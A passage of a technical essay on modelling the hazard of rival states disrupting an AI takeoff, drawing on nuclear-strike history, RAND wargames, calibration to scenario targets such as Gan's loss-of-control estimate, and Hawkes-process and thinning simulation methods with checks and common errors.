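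Some research supports a hazard that depends on capability. Sobek, Foster and Robison argue that a nuclear programme changes the balance of power gradually, which gives rivals time and reason to use force before the programme is complete, and their analysis of many countries supports this. But research on states that could build a bomb but haven't has found either fewer disputes or no clear effect. Capability may therefore provoke an attack up to some level and deter one beyond it.

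**How AI differs.** The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and the attacks in Fuhrmann's main list all hit states without them. States have considered striking nuclear-armed rivals, as the Soviet Union did with China in 1969, but the only attempted strike on one that he records is Iraq's firing of Scud missiles at Israel's Dimona site during the 1991 war. Israel, which carried out both peacetime raids, already had nuclear weapons, so its raids resemble a leader defending a monopoly more than a laggard trying to stop a leader. All the targets in the main list were also non-democratic, so the record is a better guide to American attacks on Chinese projects than to Chinese attacks on American ones.

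Iraq and Syria each depended on one main facility, but a leading AI company uses many data centres and can copy its models between them, so a bombing raid would be less effective. But cyber sabotage is cheaper than a bombing raid and easier to deny, so it may happen more often.

Outsiders struggle to tell civilian from military use of both technologies. Israel bombed Iraq's Osiraq reactor even though it was a civilian plant under international safeguards. Inspections of data centres might likewise fail to reassure a rival.

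A modeller can allow for these differences by counting each nuclear case as a fraction of a case. If each counts as a quarter, the two attacks and eight decisions to hold back give a 95% range for P(K < L) of 3% to 77%. The analogue then narrows the prior only slightly, which seems about right for evidence this indirect.

### What wargames show about triggers

Wargames can at least confront officials with a simulated sudden advance in AI, whereas nuclear history can't show how they would react to one. In RAND's two-hour Day After AGI exercises, 10 to 16 people play members of the US National Security Council responding to a crisis. Girven reports that RAND had run nine scenarios a total of 52 times, with the aim of "not prediction but preparedness".

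*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a game that opened with a cyberattack of unknown origin that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. The players' advice depended mainly on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they considered the attack an act of war that called for a forceful response to pre-empt Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted to cooperate with China quickly. Uncertainty about whether more attacks were coming made them favour more aggressive responses.

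For a Hawkes model, this suggests that the branching ratio n should depend on whom the victim blames, since the same attack could provoke retaliation or bring rivals together. It also suggests that n rises when the victim expects further attacks, even if none follow.

In RAND's other published scenario, China announces a $200 billion project to reach AGI within a year. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) found that players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to counter its progress or speed up America's. Those who worried more about AI's dangers to humanity were willing to give up some advantage for an understanding with China. The perceived lead may therefore raise or lower the hazard, depending on which danger leaders take more seriously.

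Games that include several governments can also show how rivals misread each other. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a Sino-American crisis simulation that Swaine helped to organise, in which the American team thought it was signalling restraint while the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. *Seeing the future of AI* (Axios, 2025) reports that in Intelligence Rising, a strategy game about AI, governments that feel they are behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI. The game's facilitators have also seen chip supply disruptions slow AI without stopping it, and make the world less stable.

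As with the AI 2027 exercises, the frequency of attacks in these games is not a real-world rate. All four Robot Insurgency runs contained a deadly cyberattack because RAND wrote it into the scenario. The game clock jumped a week between the two turns, so there were no uneventful months. Nobody played China, so nobody had to decide whether to attack. RAND also adjusted the scenario between runs, and the players varied, from three former or current senior officials and eight government staff in one run to no senior officials and nine junior analysts in another.

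Games can still help to estimate the ratio between two hazards if the organisers change one thing at a time. Suppose they run 20 games in which the leader is 3 months ahead and 20 in which it is 12 months ahead, and the laggard attacks in 4 of the first set and 10 of the second. The cumulative hazards per game are 0.22 and 0.69, so the longer lead roughly triples the hazard. That ratio could inform the slope of the lead curve, but the curve's height would have to come from another source. Even with 40 games, the 95% range for the ratio runs from about 1 to 10.

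Researchers can run far more games with AI players. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran a game in which AI systems played two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. They argue that we don't yet know what causes escalation in such games. Researchers could measure precisely how one AI model behaves over a thousand runs and still learn little about human leaders.

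### Fitting the model to a scenario

When neither events nor analogues are enough to set the parameters, a modeller can choose the outcomes that a scenario should produce and work back to the parameters that produce them. Gan's model of safety research, the clearest example, takes two of its targets from the AI Futures Project's worked example, in which a takeoff at full speed lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. The 75% concerns loss of control over AI, not disruption by rivals.

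The fit starts from the total. A 75% chance corresponds to a cumulative hazard of ln 4, or 1.386. In Gan's exponential curve, e^(κF), κ is 2 ln 3, which produces the ninefold rise in hazard per unit of capability. The only unknown left is the starting value b, which must satisfy

b · (e^κ − 1)/κ = 1.386.

This gives b = 0.381 per unit of capability, rising to 3.43 by the end. A separate constant sets the speed of research so that the takeoff lasts 18 months. Gan assumes that strict regulation has the same effect as a 12-month pause at the start, then fits the productivity of safety research to a third target, a 40% chance of catastrophe under such regulation.

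The fit shows that the judgements together imply a monthly hazard that climbs from 0.0047 to 1.20 as capability accelerates, with three-quarters of the danger in the last three months. Someone who finds the final rate implausible has a reason to reconsider the 75%, the 18 months or the assumed shape. Gan also reruns the model with a 36-month takeoff, and all but one of the policy comparisons keep their direction.

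But the fit isn't evidence that the judgements are right, because the model has one adjustable constant for each target. It reproduces all three targets exactly, and would have matched a target of 5% just as well. Gan notes that Samotsvety, a forecasting group, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25% by 2100, and that surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5% to 10%. A 5% chance corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.051, a twenty-seventh of Gan's. Samotsvety's figure covers most of a century, so it isn't directly comparable with one for an 18-month takeoff.

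Fitting the model to its targets also can't determine parameters that don't affect those targets. Gan assumes that half the hazard is state hazard and half is step hazard, but any split would give a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. The split affects the result only at other speeds. If the takeoff went half as fast at every level and the extra time added no safety knowledge, the chance of catastrophe would stay at 75% with pure step hazard, rise to 87.5% with an even split and reach 94% with pure state hazard.

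A modeller can use the same method for disruptions, with a target that concerns rivals. Suppose Delaney's 42% applies to a 24-month takeoff, which he does not assume. If the hazard rises tenfold as capability grows steadily, it has to start at 0.58% a month and end at 5.8%. These rates restate Delaney's credences using two added assumptions, one about timing and one about shape. Gan's paper on agreements shows this kind of dependence clearly in a table that marks each parameter as a target, an assumption, a fitted value or an implication of the model. Any calibrated hazard should come with a similar table.

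## Run the model inside a takeoff simulation and check it

Even a well-calibrated hazard isn't a forecast until it runs alongside a model of AI progress, because each affects the other.

### Capability and disruptions in one process

The joint model's state consists of the capability index c, computing power K, the current regime, and the excitation left over from past disruptions. Between disruptions, capability and compute follow their growth equations with no randomness. A disruption makes the state jump, and the modeller then recalculates the hazard from the new state. This is a piecewise-deterministic process, which *Optimization of piecewise-deterministic Markov models* (Davis, 1984) describes as a mixture of deterministic motion and random jumps. Some jumps come at random times, while others happen for certain when the state hits a boundary. For example, if a government always intervenes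 when c reaches 0.8, then c = 0.8 is a boundary.

The modeller has to supply the growth equations, the hazard in each state, and a rule for what each event does. Gan's takeoff model provides a growth equation:

dc/dt = 0.01746 · 10^c · √(0.5K).

The factor 10^c represents AI speeding up research, and 0.5 is the share of compute that goes to capability research. K starts at 1 and doubles every six months. Capability then takes about 15 months to reach 0.5 and only three more to reach 1.

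A strike on data centres would reduce K, destroying a trained model might reduce c, and a blockade might switch the regime to crisis. The growth equation then determines the length of the delay. Suppose a strike permanently destroys 30% of compute and the rest keeps doubling every six months. The takeoff finishes 2.1 months late if the strike comes at the start, 1.0 months late if it comes in month 12, and 0.4 months late if it comes in month 16, when little research remains.

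If the Hawkes kernel is exponential, the simulation can track excitation with a single number that jumps by n/τ at each disruption and then decays at a rate of 1/τ. With other kernels, it has to store the dates of all past disruptions.

### Simulating by thinning

The simplest exact method is thinning, from Lewis and Shedler (1979), in *Simulation of nonhomogeneous poisson processes by thinning*. It generates too many candidate events at a high constant rate and then deletes some of them at random, so that the rest occur at the right rate. Ogata extended it to processes whose rate depends on past events. *Lecture Notes* (2018), an introduction to point processes, sets out Ogata's version, which works as follows for a takeoff:

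1. Choose a look-ahead period, such as three months, and a bound that the hazard can't exceed during that period unless an event happens.
2. Draw a waiting time from an exponential distribution with mean 1/bound.
3. If the wait is longer than the look-ahead period, move the state forward to the end of the period and return to step 1.
4. Otherwise, move the state forward to the candidate time and calculate the hazard λ there.
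5. Accept the candidate with probability λ/bound. If it passes, draw the event's type and size and apply its effects. If it fails, change nothing.
6. Return to step 1, and stop when c reaches 1.

If there are several types of event, λ is the sum of their hazards, and the sum of the bounds on those hazards is a bound on λ. The type of an accepted event is drawn at random, with probabilities proportional to the hazards. *Stochastic compliance/evasion dynamics in tax models* (2026) does this for two causes of jumps in taxpayers' behaviour, audits and imitation. The start and end of a crisis can be two more types of event that only change the regime.

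If a hazard rises between events, its upper bound must allow for the rise. When the hazard grows with c, the modeller can use its value at the end of the look-ahead period. Excitation only fades between events, so its current value is already an upper bound. For a Hawkes process with a rising background rate, the bound is the background rate at the end of the period plus the current excitation.

Suppose the hazard is 0.512% × 10^c a month, and c rises steadily from 0 to 1 over 24 months. The hazard is then 1.62% in month 12, and its upper bound over the next three months is 2.16%. If a candidate event falls in month 14, when the hazard is 1.96%, the simulation accepts it with probability 1.96/2.16, or 91%.

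A single bound for the whole takeoff would also work, but the simulation would reject more candidates. In this example, it would accept 39% of them, compared with 87% when it resets the bound every three months. Lemaire, Thieullen and Thomas (2016), in *Exact simulation of the jump times*, show that the results are exact for any choice of periods. In their models of nerve cells, resetting the bound after each jump halved the computing time, and also adjusting the bound between jumps halved the time again. If the periods are too short, updating the bound takes more time than it saves.

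Drawing the next waiting time from the current hazard ignores any later change in the rate. *Nonstationary Poisson Processes* (2006), a set of teaching slides, calls this mistake inertia error. In the example, it would give an 11.6% chance of at least one disruption instead of the correct 38.1%.

### One takeoff, four hazards

The following comparison uses a takeoff simple enough to solve by formula, so readers can check their own simulations against it. Capability c rises steadily from 0 to 1 over 24 months, no earlier disruption still has an effect, and each disruption adds three months to the finishing date. The hazard follows the planned path of c even after a disruption. The numbers are illustrative, and the inputs give each specification an expected 0.48 disruptions over the 24 months.

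| Specification | Inputs (rates per month) |
|---|---|
| Constant | Hazard 2% |
| Rising with capability | Hazard 0.512% × 10^c |
| Hawkes | Background rate 1.091%, branching ratio 0.5, exponential kernel with an average delay of two months |
| Two regimes | Hazard 0.2% in calm and 24.6% in crisis, entry rate 2%, exit rate 20%, starting in calm |

The average delay is therefore 1.44 months in every case, but the other results differ.

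| Specification | Chance of at least one disruption | Median month of the first, if any | Average number, if any | Chance of a delay of nine months or more | Standard deviation of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 38.1% | 10.6 | 1.26 | 1.3% | 2.1 months |
| Rising with capability | 38.1% | 16.7 | 1.26 | 1.3% | 2.1 months |
| Hawkes | 23.0% | 11.2 | 2.08 | 5.5% | 3.8 months |
| Two regimes | 24.6% | 12.2 | 1.95 | 6.0% | 3.2 months |

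Letting the hazard rise with capability changes only the timing of disruptions. Events still occur independently and H is still 0.48, so the number of disruptions has the same distribution as with a constant rate. But 43% of first disruptions come in the last six months, compared with 21% under the constant rate.

Clustering, by contrast, hardly changes the timing of the first disruption but concentrates the same expected number of disruptions in fewer takeoffs. A project with six months of slack in its schedule would overrun it about four times as often under the Hawkes or two-regime specification as under a constant rate, which can't be seen from the average delay alone.

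The Hawkes and two-regime rows are similar even though their causes differ, which is another reason you can't tell the two models apart from a short record. The variance in the number of disruptions is 3.4 times the mean for the Hawkes process and 2.4 times the mean for the two-regime model.

The expected number for the Hawkes process over T months is

(μ / (1 − n)) · [T − (nτ / (1 − n)) · (1 − e^(−(1−n)T/τ))].

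*Recursive computation of the Hawkes cumulants* (Privault, 2020) also gives a method for computing the variance and higher moments. In this example the variance is 1.62, and a simulation that doesn't reproduce it has a bug. With 10,000 runs, the standard error of an estimated probability near 25% is about 0.4 percentage points.

High branching ratios require more runs. Privault uses the result that the variance of the number of events in a family is n/(1 − n)³, where n is the branching ratio. At n = 0.5 the standard deviation is 2, equal to the average family size. At n = 0.9 it is 30, three times the average, so estimating the average with the same relative precision takes nine times as many families.

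### Do the waiting times look right?

Code that reproduces the formulas can still contain the wrong model. The standard check is to measure the time between events in units of cumulative hazard instead of months. If the model is right, these rescaled waiting times are independent draws from an exponential distribution with a mean of 1.

The invented record used earlier, with six disruptions in months 12, 30, 41, 48, 53 and 58, illustrates this check. Under the fitted constant rate of 10% a month, the rescaled waits are 1.2, 1.8, 1.1, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.5. They get shorter, which suggests that the rate should rise. Under the fitted rising hazard, they are 0.4, 1.1, 1.1, 1.0, 0.9 and 1.1, with no clear trend. These look more even than exponential waits usually are, but six are too few to tell.

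An unusually long rescaled wait marks a period when the model predicted events that didn't occur. The modeller can then look for a cause, such as a diplomatic agreement or a change in how victims report attacks.

Formal tests of these waits usually use the same events that the modeller fitted the parameters to, which makes the waits look better than they should. Kling and Vetter (2024), in *On goodness-of-fit testing for self-exciting point processes*, found that the usual test then rarely rejects any model. They propose simulating many records from the fitted model, refitting the model to each one, and seeing how large the test statistic gets when the model is true. With about 30 expected events, this version wrongly rejected a true Poisson model close to the intended 5% of the time. It was also much better than the usual test at detecting that Hawkes data did not fit a Poisson model.

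They applied both tests to volcanic eruptions outside the tropics over about a million years. The usual test did not reject a Poisson process (p = 0.42). The new test did (p = 0.03), but it did not reject a Hawkes process (p = 0.80). Their proof that the method works so far covers only Poisson processes, though the method also performed well in simulations of Hawkes processes.

Records that give only the month of each event need extra care. *Rescaling, thinning or complementing?* (2010) describes a "naïve" rescaling that adds up the probability of an event in each time bin. With a hazard of 25% a month, the probability of at least one event in a month is only 22%, so this method makes the rescaled waits about 12% too short. Adding up the hazard instead avoids this error.

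*Lecture Notes* recommends checking features that the fitting did not use directly. For disruptions, these could be the longest quiet period and the largest number of events in any one year. If the real record had five disruptions in its worst year and only 1% of simulated records reach five in any year, the model probably has too little clustering.

### Does the model predict better than a constant rate?

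A stricter check is to fit the model only to the earlier part of the record and score its predictions by the log-likelihood, log L, of the later events. The natural benchmark is a constant rate fitted to the same early period.

Suppose the analyst fits both hazards to the first 45 months of the six-event record, which contain three disruptions. The constant rate is 6.7% a month and predicts 1.0 disruptions in the last 15 months. The rising hazard predicts 2.4, and the actual number is three. The constant rate scores −9.1 and the rising hazard scores −7.9, so the hidden events were about 3.5 times as probable under the rising hazard. This is mild evidence for the rising hazard, but with only three hidden events it could easily be luck.

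For a Hawkes model, the rate at each hidden event should depend on the hidden events before it. Otherwise the score doesn't measure how well the model predicts in the short term, which is what it is meant to do. The modeller should also split the record by date, since a random split would let the model learn from events later than the ones it is tested on.

### Would other plausible parameters change the conclusion?

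Sensitivity analysis reruns the model with other plausible values. The table changes one parameter of the Hawkes specification at a time.

| Parameter | Values tried | Chance of at least one disruption | Expected number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background rate | 0.55% and 2.18% a month | 12% and 41% | 0.24 and 0.96 |
| Branching ratio | 0.3 and 0.7 | 23% for both | 0.36 and 0.71 |
| Average delay | One week and six months | 23% for both | 0.52 and 0.41 |

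An analyst interested only in the chance of a first disruption can therefore tolerate great uncertainty about the branching ratio and the delay.

Testing a decision is more useful than testing a number. Suppose a government can either halve the background rate, by removing reasons for a first attack, or halve the branching ratio n, by restraining retaliation. With n at 0.5, the first option cuts the expected number of disruptions from 0.48 to 0.24, and the second cuts it to 0.34. With n at 0.8, the first cuts it from 0.91 to 0.46, and the second cuts it to 0.41. The better choice changes from the first option to the second when n is about 0.75. If the evidence can't show whether the true value is above or below 0.75, we can't use the model to tell which policy prevents more disruptions.

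Changing one parameter at a time can miss combinations that matter, such as a high branching ratio with a short delay, so the modeller should also draw a full set of parameters from their priors for each run. The specification should also vary between runs, because moving from the constant rate to the Hawkes process changed the chance of a disruption by 15 percentage points without changing the expected number.

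Randomness in the simulation can hide small differences between policies. Using the same random numbers for both policies removes much of this noise, but this is awkward with thinning, which uses an unpredictable number of draws per event. Inversion instead draws one exponential number with a mean of 1 and finds when the cumulative hazard reaches it. *Nonstationary Poisson Processes* recommends inversion when the cumulative hazard is easy to invert, as it is for the constant and rising hazards here.

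### Common errors

**Monthly probabilities above one.** Many simulations advance in monthly steps and use the monthly hazard as a probability. Gan's hazard of losing control over AI reaches 1.20 a month at the end of the takeoff, which would give a probability of 120%. The correct chance of at least one event at that rate is 1 − e^(−1.2), or 70%. *Convergence of the Discrete-Time Compound Hawkes Process with Exponential or Erlang Kernel* (2021) analyses a scheme that treats an event as certain once the rate times the length of the step reaches 1. This keeps the probability valid, but allows at most one event per step, so long steps will undercount bursts. An easy test is to halve the step, which should barely change the results if the step is short enough.

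**A branching ratio that drifts past 1.** If the branching ratio n starts at 0.4 and grows exponentially with capability, tripling over the 24-month takeoff, it passes 1 in month 20. The modeller may intend this, but it can also happen unnoticed when n depends on several uncertain parameters. The signs are a few runs with enormous numbers of disruptions and a mean that jumps with each additional one, while the median stays the same. Lambe and colleagues keep n below 1 when fitting their models to guarantee stability. In a takeoff simulation, it is better to plot n over time in each run and decide whether the high values are believable.

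Disruptions' clustering is counted twice if a modeller fits a regime-switching model and a Hawkes model separately to the same record, then puts both effects into one simulation. Each model already explains the clustering by itself. Adding a branching ratio of 0.5 to the two-regime specification raises the expected number of disruptions from 0.48 to 0.87. The chance of at least one stays at 24.6%, so an analyst who looks only at that figure won't notice the error. It shows up when simulated records have more events and larger bursts than the real one. Fitting both effects together avoids the error, if there are enough data.

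The four-way comparison kept the hazard on its planned path and stopped counting disruptions after 24 months. In a full simulation, each disruption should hold capability back and prolong the takeoff. If the code ignores this slowdown, runs with several disruptions will have the same capability in month 24 as runs with none.

The size of this error depends on how long each disruption lasts. Suppose each one stops progress for d months, and another during the stoppage adds d more. At a hazard of λ, a stoppage then leads to an average of λd further disruptions, so λd acts like a branching ratio. The expected number before the takeoff finishes is

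∫ λ / (1 − λd) dt,

where the integral covers only the 24 months of progress. For the hazard that rises with capability, three-month stoppages increase the expected number only from 0.48 to 0.53. With 12-month stoppages it is 0.77, and the average delay is 9.3 months instead of 5.8. If each stoppage lasted 20 months, λd would pass 1 just before the finish, and some simulated takeoffs might never end.
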